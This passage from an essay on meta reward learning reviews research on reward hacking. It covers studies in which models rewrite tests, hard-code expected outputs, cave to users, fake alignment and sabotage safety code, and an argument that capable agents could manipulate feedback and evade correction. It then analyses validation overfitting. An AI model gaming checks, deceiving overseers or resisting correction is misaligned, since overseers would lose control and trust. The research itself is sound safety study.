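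Models can score highly without any real success. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) cites work showing that models can sometimes solve the main benchmarks with near-perfect accuracy by hacking alone. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), the models' task includes citing the causes of a decision. The overall score rewarded indiscriminate citation on synthetic cases, and it did the same on held-out cases based on real material because the scoring rule had not changed.

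It is less clear what happens when the scoring rule does change. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), by Taylor and colleagues, trained models mostly on deliberate examples of reward hacking. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), models trained on such low-stakes demonstrations go on to find new exploits in new environments and sometimes misbehave more broadly. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied Claude models that had learned to hack coding tasks. Khalifa and colleagues, summarizing the results, report that these models later pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety-related code in unrelated settings.

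Khalifa and colleagues measured how much cheating carried over from their own puzzles to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. The models saw at most three of each problem's tests. Another language model checked the solutions that passed these visible tests and flagged any that cheated, for instance by copying the expected outputs into the code. After training on the puzzles, the share of passing solutions flagged rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For Qwen3-8B, it was still only 3% after fine-tuning and rose to 17% after reinforcement learning.

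The models also changed how they cheated. On the puzzles they mostly rewrote the test, and on HumanEval they wrote the expected outputs into their code. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit whatever earns reward. That seems plausible, but the rate counts only solutions that pass the visible tests, so it would also rise if training had made the models worse at solving the problems honestly.

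Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, found that reward hacking can carry over between more distant tasks. They trained one model to game coding tasks, then tested whether it would stick to a correct answer when a user disagreed. It gave in 58.7% of the time, up from 36.2%, although nothing in its training had rewarded giving in. Training a model to agree with users also raised its rate of gaming code from 4.2% to 28.3%. These models were built to look for exploits while evading a detector, so the figures probably overstate the effect of ordinary training.

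Whether exploiting carries over to new problems also depends on the model. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes models fine-tuned on 371 examples of 13 types of coding exploit and tested on 13 other types. When prompted to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35% of the new ones. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS 20B still exploited about 25% of the problems, but Qwen 3 32B exploited under 5%. In earlier experiments by the same group, Qwen 3 models trained with reinforcement learning alone learned to hack very slowly, if at all.

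In meta reward learning, carry-over to new tasks is harmful only if the exploit also raises the validation score. Suppose the outer loop scores policies on HumanEval's hidden tests. A model that copies the visible outputs into its code will fail most of those tests, so its validation score will drop and the outer loop will move away from the reward that produced the habit. Carry-over helps here because it exposes the exploit during validation. A model like Qwen 3 32B could be a harder case. If it tampered in training but behaved honestly everywhere else, its validation score would be fine and the outer loop would leave the reward for tampering in place.

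### A better score for the outer loop

So the outer score should differ from the inner one, and the method allows this. For example, the validation score could be a check that is impractical to run on every training answer, rather than the outcome reward.

The penalty $p$ in *Countdown-Code* shows what this could achieve. Khalifa and colleagues did not tune it with an outer loop, but they tried values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, starting from the model fine-tuned on the contaminated solutions. Larger penalties suppressed tampering more, and the model kept getting better at the puzzles. On HumanEval, the rate of flagged solutions fell from 38% to as little as 15%. An outer loop that scored policies on the original puzzles, instead of on whether the test passed, would presumably have raised $p$ as well. (Simply instructing the model not to tamper worked much worse. The stricter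 version of the instruction brought its success on the puzzles down to zero.)

The work needed to produce such a score depends on the version of meta reward learning. With MeRL, a person could read each stored validation success once and throw out the spurious ones. BoRL produces a new policy in every trial, so with 100 validation questions and the 384 trials of the WikiSQL experiment, someone would have to grade 38,400 programs, although many would be repeats. For *Countdown-Code* itself, Khalifa and colleagues recommend the simpler approach of filtering the fine-tuning data once with an exact check, and using the tampering penalty where that isn't feasible. An outer score that takes a lot of work to produce makes more sense when the exploit isn't known in advance, so nobody can write a detector for it.

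The expensive score doesn't need to be very accurate, as long as its errors are random. Suppose a grader gives the wrong verdict with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the answer. A policy whose true success rate is $v$ then gets an expected score of

$$\varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,v.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, true rates of 0.6 and 0.8 give scores of 0.58 and 0.74. The gap shrinks, but the better policy still scores higher, and this holds for any $\varepsilon$ below one half. An exploitable error, however, raises the scores of only the policies that find it. The training runs in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* show the same contrast. With random noise in the reward, the true reward fell somewhat and then levelled off. In the runs where the model could exploit the reward, a gap between the measured and true rewards opened in the first steps and kept growing.

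Human judgement is the usual candidate for a better score, but its errors are systematic. People tend to like agreement, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes answer length as a persistent target when the reward does not separate length from the quality of the content. The choice of judge also matters a lot, since a user who wrongly disputes an answer may be pleased when the model gives in, while an expert who knows the answer will mark the same response down. Given what Beigi and colleagues found, a policy trained on code may also exploit human judges.

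One could also plant exploits on purpose. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* adds loopholes to existing tasks so that a program can detect with certainty whether a model has used one, and EleutherAI plans to test easily hackable problems as a warning signal in evaluation sets. An outer loop could subtract points for every planted loophole that a policy uses. That would discourage exploits similar to the planted ones. Whether it would discourage others depends on the same carry-over between exploits, which varies greatly between models.

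### User feedback as the outer score

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) propose a much more ambitious version of the two-level idea. They argue that future agents should learn mainly from grounded signals, which are measured consequences of the agents' actions, such as heart rate, exam results, profit and carbon dioxide levels. Because any single signal would be a poor goal for a general assistant, they suggest a reward function, perhaps a neural network, that combines the signals to suit the user's request. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken.

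The user then reports how satisfied they are, and this feedback adjusts the reward function. Silver and Sutton describe this as a bi-level optimization, with user feedback as the top-level goal and the grounded signals at the lower level. In meta reward learning, the signals correspond to the features, the reward function's parameters to $\phi$, and the user's satisfaction to the outer score.

The score proposed in Meta Reward Learning should be better than the usual human ratings because people judge the results of acting on an answer, whereas raters normally judge the answer before anyone has acted on it. A user who has tried a plan is harder to fool than an expert who has only read it, so a plan that merely sounds good should score lower.

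Silver and Sutton also see a safety benefit in people being able to correct a bad reward function as they go along. If an agent started to cover the world in paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it got very far. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set each other when they notice someone gaming the system. They acknowledge that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment" and that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods.

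Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, replies that the plan would fail for a sufficiently capable agent. Byrnes works on the safety of reinforcement learning agents, and he agrees with Silver and Sutton that powerful AI will probably be a reinforcement learning agent. He first argues that an agent can game every signal. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or bribe whoever runs the Spanish exam. A powerful enough agent could also game the user's feedback by forcing or manipulating them into giving good reports.

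He thinks the second level doesn't solve this. He pictures it as a small learning system that uses feedback from a "good" button and a "bad" button to set the weights on perhaps a hundred measured inputs, though he warns that he may have misread a vague description. He calls the space of possible reward functions a "100-dimensional snake pit". If every function in it leads a powerful agent to dangerous behaviour, it makes no difference how cleverly the system chooses among them.

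The 2019 method has the same limit, because its outer loop can only reweight the designers' features. The logic is sound if every option is bad. Byrnes supports that premise with examples of single signals and simple combinations, but these don't show that every function a neural network could compute from a user's whole history with the agent is bad. On the other hand, Silver and Sutton don't name one reward function in the space that would be safe to maximize, and it seems fair to expect one from them, since they propose the plan.

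Their better defence is that a reward function only has to be safe until the next correction. The disagreement is therefore about whether corrections will keep working. Byrnes calls the cycle of training an agent, seeing what goes wrong and changing the reward "a great approach for today", and he expects it to keep working for a while. But he thinks it will stop working once an agent can plan well enough to treat correction as an obstacle. Such an agent would behave well for as long as people could change it.

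Held-out tests would not help against an agent like that. In the table task, the policy can't affect the answer key, so a wrong rule shows up as a wrong answer. In *Countdown-Code*, the model can rewrite the test but not the researchers' separate check. But in Silver and Sutton's proposal, the person who supplies the outer score is part of the environment the agent acts on, and the proposal describes no way to protect the feedback from the agent's influence. Byrnes seems right that this gap is serious, but it is much harder to say how soon it would matter, because his argument concerns agents far more capable than any in these experiments.

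## How far tuning on a validation set can be trusted

A validation score becomes less reliable once someone tunes a reward on it, even if no agent can tamper with the score. For a policy chosen without looking at the validation set, the success rate there is an unbiased estimate of success on new contexts. But the outer loop searches for the $\phi$ with the highest validation score, and a $\phi$ can score well because it teaches a better rule or because it happens to suit those particular contexts. On average, the winning score therefore overestimates success on new contexts.

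### Six mazes out of sixty

In the 2019 maze, MeRL raised validation success from 73.0% to 83.0%. Test success, measured on new mazes, rose less than half as much, from 69.8% to 74.5%.

There were 60 validation mazes, so a gain of ten points means solving six more mazes. For a policy with a true success rate of $p$, the standard error of the measured rate on $n$ mazes is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 5.2 points for $p = 0.8$ and $n = 60$. On the 300 test mazes it is about half that. The margins that Agarwal and colleagues print beside their scores measure how much five training runs differ on the same mazes, not this standard error. More runs would reduce the uncertainty from training, but not the uncertainty from validating on a sample of 60 mazes.

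MeRL did 8.5 points better in validation than in test, but part of that gap probably has nothing to do with the reward. The other three agents also did about 3 points better in validation, including the one that trained only on correct paths and had no auxiliary reward. The validation mazes may have been a little easier. The remaining 5.5 points or so of MeRL's gap seem to come from tuning the reward on those mazes.

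BoRL ran 2,064 trials against the same 60 mazes, yet its gap was no larger than that of the agents without an auxiliary reward. This may be because a BoRL policy depends on a single setting of 18 numbers, while MeRL's final policy depends on a sequence of thousands of settings, each adjusted to raise validation success. That sequence gives MeRL far more room to fit the quirks of the 60 mazes. But this is one experiment with one split, and BoRL may just have found fewer quirks to exploit.

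The results on table questions show no such inflation. MeRL outscored MAPOX by 0.6 points in validation and 0.8 in testing on WikiTableQuestions, and by 0.4 and 0.6 on WikiSQL. Both validation sets contain thousands of questions.

### The best of many equal settings

Suppose $K$ settings are equally good, each with a true success rate of $v$, and their validation scores $v_1, \dots, v_K$ vary normally around $v$ with standard deviation $\sigma$. For any $t > 0$,

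$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_i v_i - v]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t(\max_i v_i - v)}\big] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t(v_i - v)}\big] \;=\; K e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ limits the expected inflation to $\ln K / t + t\sigma^2/2$. This is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2 \ln K}/\sigma$, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i v_i\big] - v \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2 \ln K}.$$

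The table gives this limit in percentage points for two sizes of validation set.

| Settings tried | 60 contexts, 80% success | 1,319 contexts, 66% success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.1 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 14.4 | 3.6 |
| 500 | 18.2 | 4.6 |
| 2,064 | 20.2 | 5.1 |

The limit grows slowly with the number of trials. Going from 50 trials to 2,064 raises it by 40%, while making the validation set four times as large halves it.

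BoRL's inflation in the maze was nowhere near 20 points. The formula is only an upper limit, and it is a loose one when scores are correlated, as they are when every trial faces the same mazes. If each pair of scores has correlation $\rho$, part of the luck is common to all of them. A batch of easy mazes raises every score, so it cannot decide which setting wins. Only the individual part can, and the limit falls to

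$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)\ln K}.$$

Two policies that each solve 80% of mazes would agree on 68% of them if their successes were independent, counting both shared successes and shared failures. If they agree on 90% instead, the correlation is $(0.90 - 0.68)/(1 - 0.68)$, or about 0.69, and the limit for 2,064 trials drops from 20 points to 11.

Real models tend to fail on the same examples. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 image classifiers and found that pairs agreed on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Models from a large random search over training settings were also very similar. BoRL's policies share an architecture and training mazes, so they are probably at least as similar.

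The derivation also assumes that nobody used earlier scores to choose later settings, but both BoRL and MeRL do. Mania and colleagues note that the error is of order $\sqrt{\log k / n}$ for $k$ models fixed in advance, but adaptive choices can push it to $\sqrt{k/n}$. With 2,064 trials and 60 mazes, the second bound is greater than 1, so it guarantees nothing. Image benchmarks have held up much better than that bound suggests. Researchers built new test sets for two of the most heavily reused ones and found little or no overfitting from adaptive reuse. But an outer loop that follows the gradient of validation success for thousands of steps seems more likely to overfit than people submitting models to a benchmark, and the maze result is consistent with that.

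### A search over fifty rewards for arithmetic

In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) searched over whole reward functions and used the test set to choose among them. A language model, Kimi K2, wrote ten rewards as short Python functions in each of five rounds. After each round, it received a ranked list of all the rewards so far with their scores, and an instruction to try something new.

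Every trial started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a three-billion-parameter model, and trained it for 500 steps on school arithmetic problems from GSM8K. Each trial added a new reward to three fixed ones. Two of the fixed rewards were given for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers, and the third was given for the right number, with partial credit for a near miss. Ahmadi and colleagues then ranked the 50 new rewards by their F1 score on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions, combined the best ones into seven ensembles, and reported the results on the same questions.

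The best single reward function gives a reward of 3 for three or more lines of reasoning, regardless of the answer. A model could earn this by padding its reasoning with extra lines. The trained model wrote about six lines on average, and its correct answers had more lines and more arithmetic per line than its wrong ones, so crude padding is unlikely.

| Rewards added to the fixed three | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy, lenient reading |
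|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.609 | 43.8% | not reported |
| Best single reward | 0.787 | 64.9% | 66.9% |
| Top three | 0.738 | 58.5% | 67.7% |
| Top five | 0.789 | 65.1% | 67.2% |
| One from each round | 0.795 | 66.0% | 67.3% |
| Five at random | 0.047 | 2.4% | not reported |

F1 gives no information beyond accuracy here. Ahmadi and colleagues chose it because it normally balances two kinds of error, but they count a wrong answer as a false positive and a missing one as a false negative. Each question is therefore correct, wrong or missing, and for an accuracy of $a$, F1 equals $2a/(1+a)$. The rise in F1 from 0.609 to 0.795 is equivalent to the rise in accuracy from 43.8% to 66.0%.

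The search used the test questions for feedback and to choose the winner, so 66.0% is a validation score. But luck cannot explain most of the 22-point gain. The standard error on 1,319 questions is 1.3 points, so picking the best of 57 equally good candidates (50 rewards and seven ensembles) would add at most 3.7 points on average. Accuracy also varies between training runs, and three runs of the best ensemble averaged 64.6% with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. Including this variation raises the limit to about 6 points. The calculation is rough because the search adapted to earlier scores, but the gain is far above that limit.

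One of those three runs is the original. The two new ones scored 65.2% and 62.7%, on average 2 points below the headline figure, which is about the drop one would expect after selecting the best result. The lower score is still 19 points above the run with only the fixed rewards, though Ahmadi and colleagues trained that baseline only once.

Smaller differences are less reliable. Ahmadi and colleagues report that their model leads its size class, 2.6 points ahead of Qwen3 4B, which scored 63.4%. Selection could easily account for that lead.

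### What the random control shows

Five rewards drawn at random did far worse than no added rewards at all. Ahmadi and colleagues conclude that the gain comes from the loop of ranking and feedback, not merely from adding more rewards. But one of the five rewards was faulty. It gave 5 points for a correct answer with at most 30 words of reasoning, and a model trained with it learned to write almost no reasoning and then an arbitrary number. On its own, this reward led to 1,270 wrong answers out of 1,319.

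The control therefore shows that one bad reward can ruin a sum of eight. Screening out such rewards is useful, but a search without feedback between rounds could do it too. Only three of the 50 rewards failed this badly, and a random draw of five would miss all three about 72% of the time. Several such draws would have made a fairer control.

The evidence that the feedback helped is weak. Average F1 rose from 0.596 in the first round to 0.632 in the last. With ten rewards per round, a single reward scoring 0.06 instead of 0.6 lowers a round's average by 0.054, which is more than the whole rise. The rise in median F1 is somewhat better evidence, though the median dipped in the third round. A second search without the ranked list would test whether the feedback caused the improvement.

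### Better arithmetic or better formatting?

An answer counts toward the accuracy figures only if it appears between the right markers. In a supplement, Ahmadi and colleagues also scored some of the models with a lenient parser that looks for a number anywhere in the response. The ensemble of three rewards scored 9.2 points higher with this parser and caught up with the larger ensembles. So the advantage of five rewards over three came entirely from where the model put its answer.

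The supplement has no lenient score for the most important run, the one with only the fixed rewards. If 9.2 points' worth of right answers in that run also went uncounted, the gain from the search would shrink from 22 points to about 14, and it would shrink further if more went uncounted.

Some of the 22-point gain probably came from recovering ability the model already had. NVIDIA's *Model Information*, a copy of Meta's documentation, lists 77.7% on GSM8K for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct before any of this training. That figure is not directly comparable with the 43.8% baseline, because it comes from a different prompt with eight worked examples and the search used a compressed version of the model. Still, the untrained model can evidently do more arithmetic than the baseline suggests.

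Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, observed this in a similar setting. A short run of reinforcement learning on mathematics raised a small model's strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5%, and the share of responses with the required answer markers from 9% to 53%. Lenient accuracy, which ignores format, changed much less, but after 2,000 further steps it had risen from 30.0% to 40.8%. The model's formatting improved before its reasoning did, so a search that ranks rewards after 500 steps may favour the ones that teach formatting fastest.

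Formatting matters much more on some tasks than on others. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) scored the stored outputs of released models twice, once with parsers from public code and once with a parser that accepts a stated answer in either of two forms. For four pairs of models with 7 billion parameters, 82% of the apparent gain on multiple-choice questions outside mathematics came from a change in format. On free-form mathematics, where the models already put their answers in the expected box before training, parsers that read the box showed almost no such effect.

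Testing on new questions can expose settings that scored well by luck, but it does not expose this problem. A model that has learned where the parser looks for an answer keeps its advantage whenever the same parser does the scoring. Lyu's check needs only stored responses and a second parser.

### What the remedies cost

The standard remedy for selection luck is a test set that plays no part in tuning, as in the 2019 experiments. Its questions can't be used for training or validation, and it works properly only once, because a researcher who goes back to tuning after a disappointing result is using it as a second validation set. It also can't stop the outer loop from picking a poor reward, only reveal the problem after tuning is over.

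Ahmadi and colleagues could easily have ranked the rewards on unused training questions and saved the test questions for the final evaluation. GSM8K has 7,473 training questions, and 500 steps with a batch size of 4 use at most 2,000 of them.

Preventing a poor choice requires a less noisy validation score. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) reanalysed a large collection of tuning runs for ordinary supervised models to measure how often a search replaces a setting with one that scores better in validation but is actually worse. Among runs where tuning had noticeably helped at some point, about 60% showed no such loss, while in about 10% the final choice was worse than the first setting tried. Larger datasets and repeated cross-validation both reduced the problem.

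Cross-validation divides the data into, say, five parts and uses each in turn for validation, so every setting needs five training runs. BoRL's 384 trials on WikiSQL would then need 1,920 training runs, or 9,600 if the cross-validation were repeated with five different divisions. Drawing a new split for every trial needs no extra training, but its benefits are less consistent. Schneider and colleagues found that it slightly increased over-tuning overall, but clearly reduced it for a single validation split with one common measure of classification. *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) describes over-tuning as an open problem.

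Rotating contexts between training and validation is harder in meta reward learning than in ordinary tuning. If a context moves from training to validation during a MeRL run, the policy has already learned from it, so success on it no longer measures generalization. BoRL restarts training for each trial, but on WikiTableQuestions it restarts from a policy that has already seen the training questions. When Agarwal and colleagues used ten different splits for their ensembles, they had to repeat the search for successful programs on each one.

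A simpler approach is to run each of the best few settings five times, as Agarwal and colleagues did on the table questions. This takes a few dozen runs at most and removes much of the luck in training, but not the luck in the choice of questions, which all five runs share. BoRL could get a similar benefit without extra runs by choosing the setting with the highest score predicted by its Gaussian process instead of the highest recorded score, because one lucky result has less effect on the prediction.

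A reward with few parameters also limits the damage. If each of 11 weights can take 16 values, there are $2^{44}$ possible rewards. Setting $K = 2^{44}$ in the earlier formula gives a limit of $7.8\sigma$, which holds for any search method, provided that each reward always produces the same policy. For a neural network with 10,000 such weights, the limit is $235\sigma$, which is too large to be useful. The drawback of using few parameters is a cruder reward. Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network would require much more validation data or some other safeguard. The argument does not cover MeRL, because its reward keeps changing during training.

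### The reusable holdout

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes Thresholdout, a procedure that protects a held-out set by restricting what anyone can learn from it. Thresholdout compares each policy's success rate in training with its success rate on the holdout. If the two are close, it reports only that they are close. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns an estimate with random noise added. The researcher never sees an exact holdout score, so no search can adapt to the details of individual questions.

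In theory, the number of policies that Thresholdout can reliably check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number found to be overfitted grows no faster than the square of that size.

That condition is awkward here because agents that learned from spurious paths in the maze did far better in training than in validation, so almost every trial would count as overfitted and use up part of the allowance. It would be better to let the outer loop tune freely on an ordinary validation set, and use Thresholdout to compare the score there with the score on a second held-out set. Thresholdout would then report a discrepancy only once the tuning began to fit the first set too closely.

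This method needs even more data, and the noise has to be large enough to hide the influence of any single context. With 60 mazes, each one accounts for 1.7 points, so the noise would probably hide the 4.7 points that MeRL gained on the test. The method is better suited to large benchmarks, where ordinary validation already goes wrong least often.
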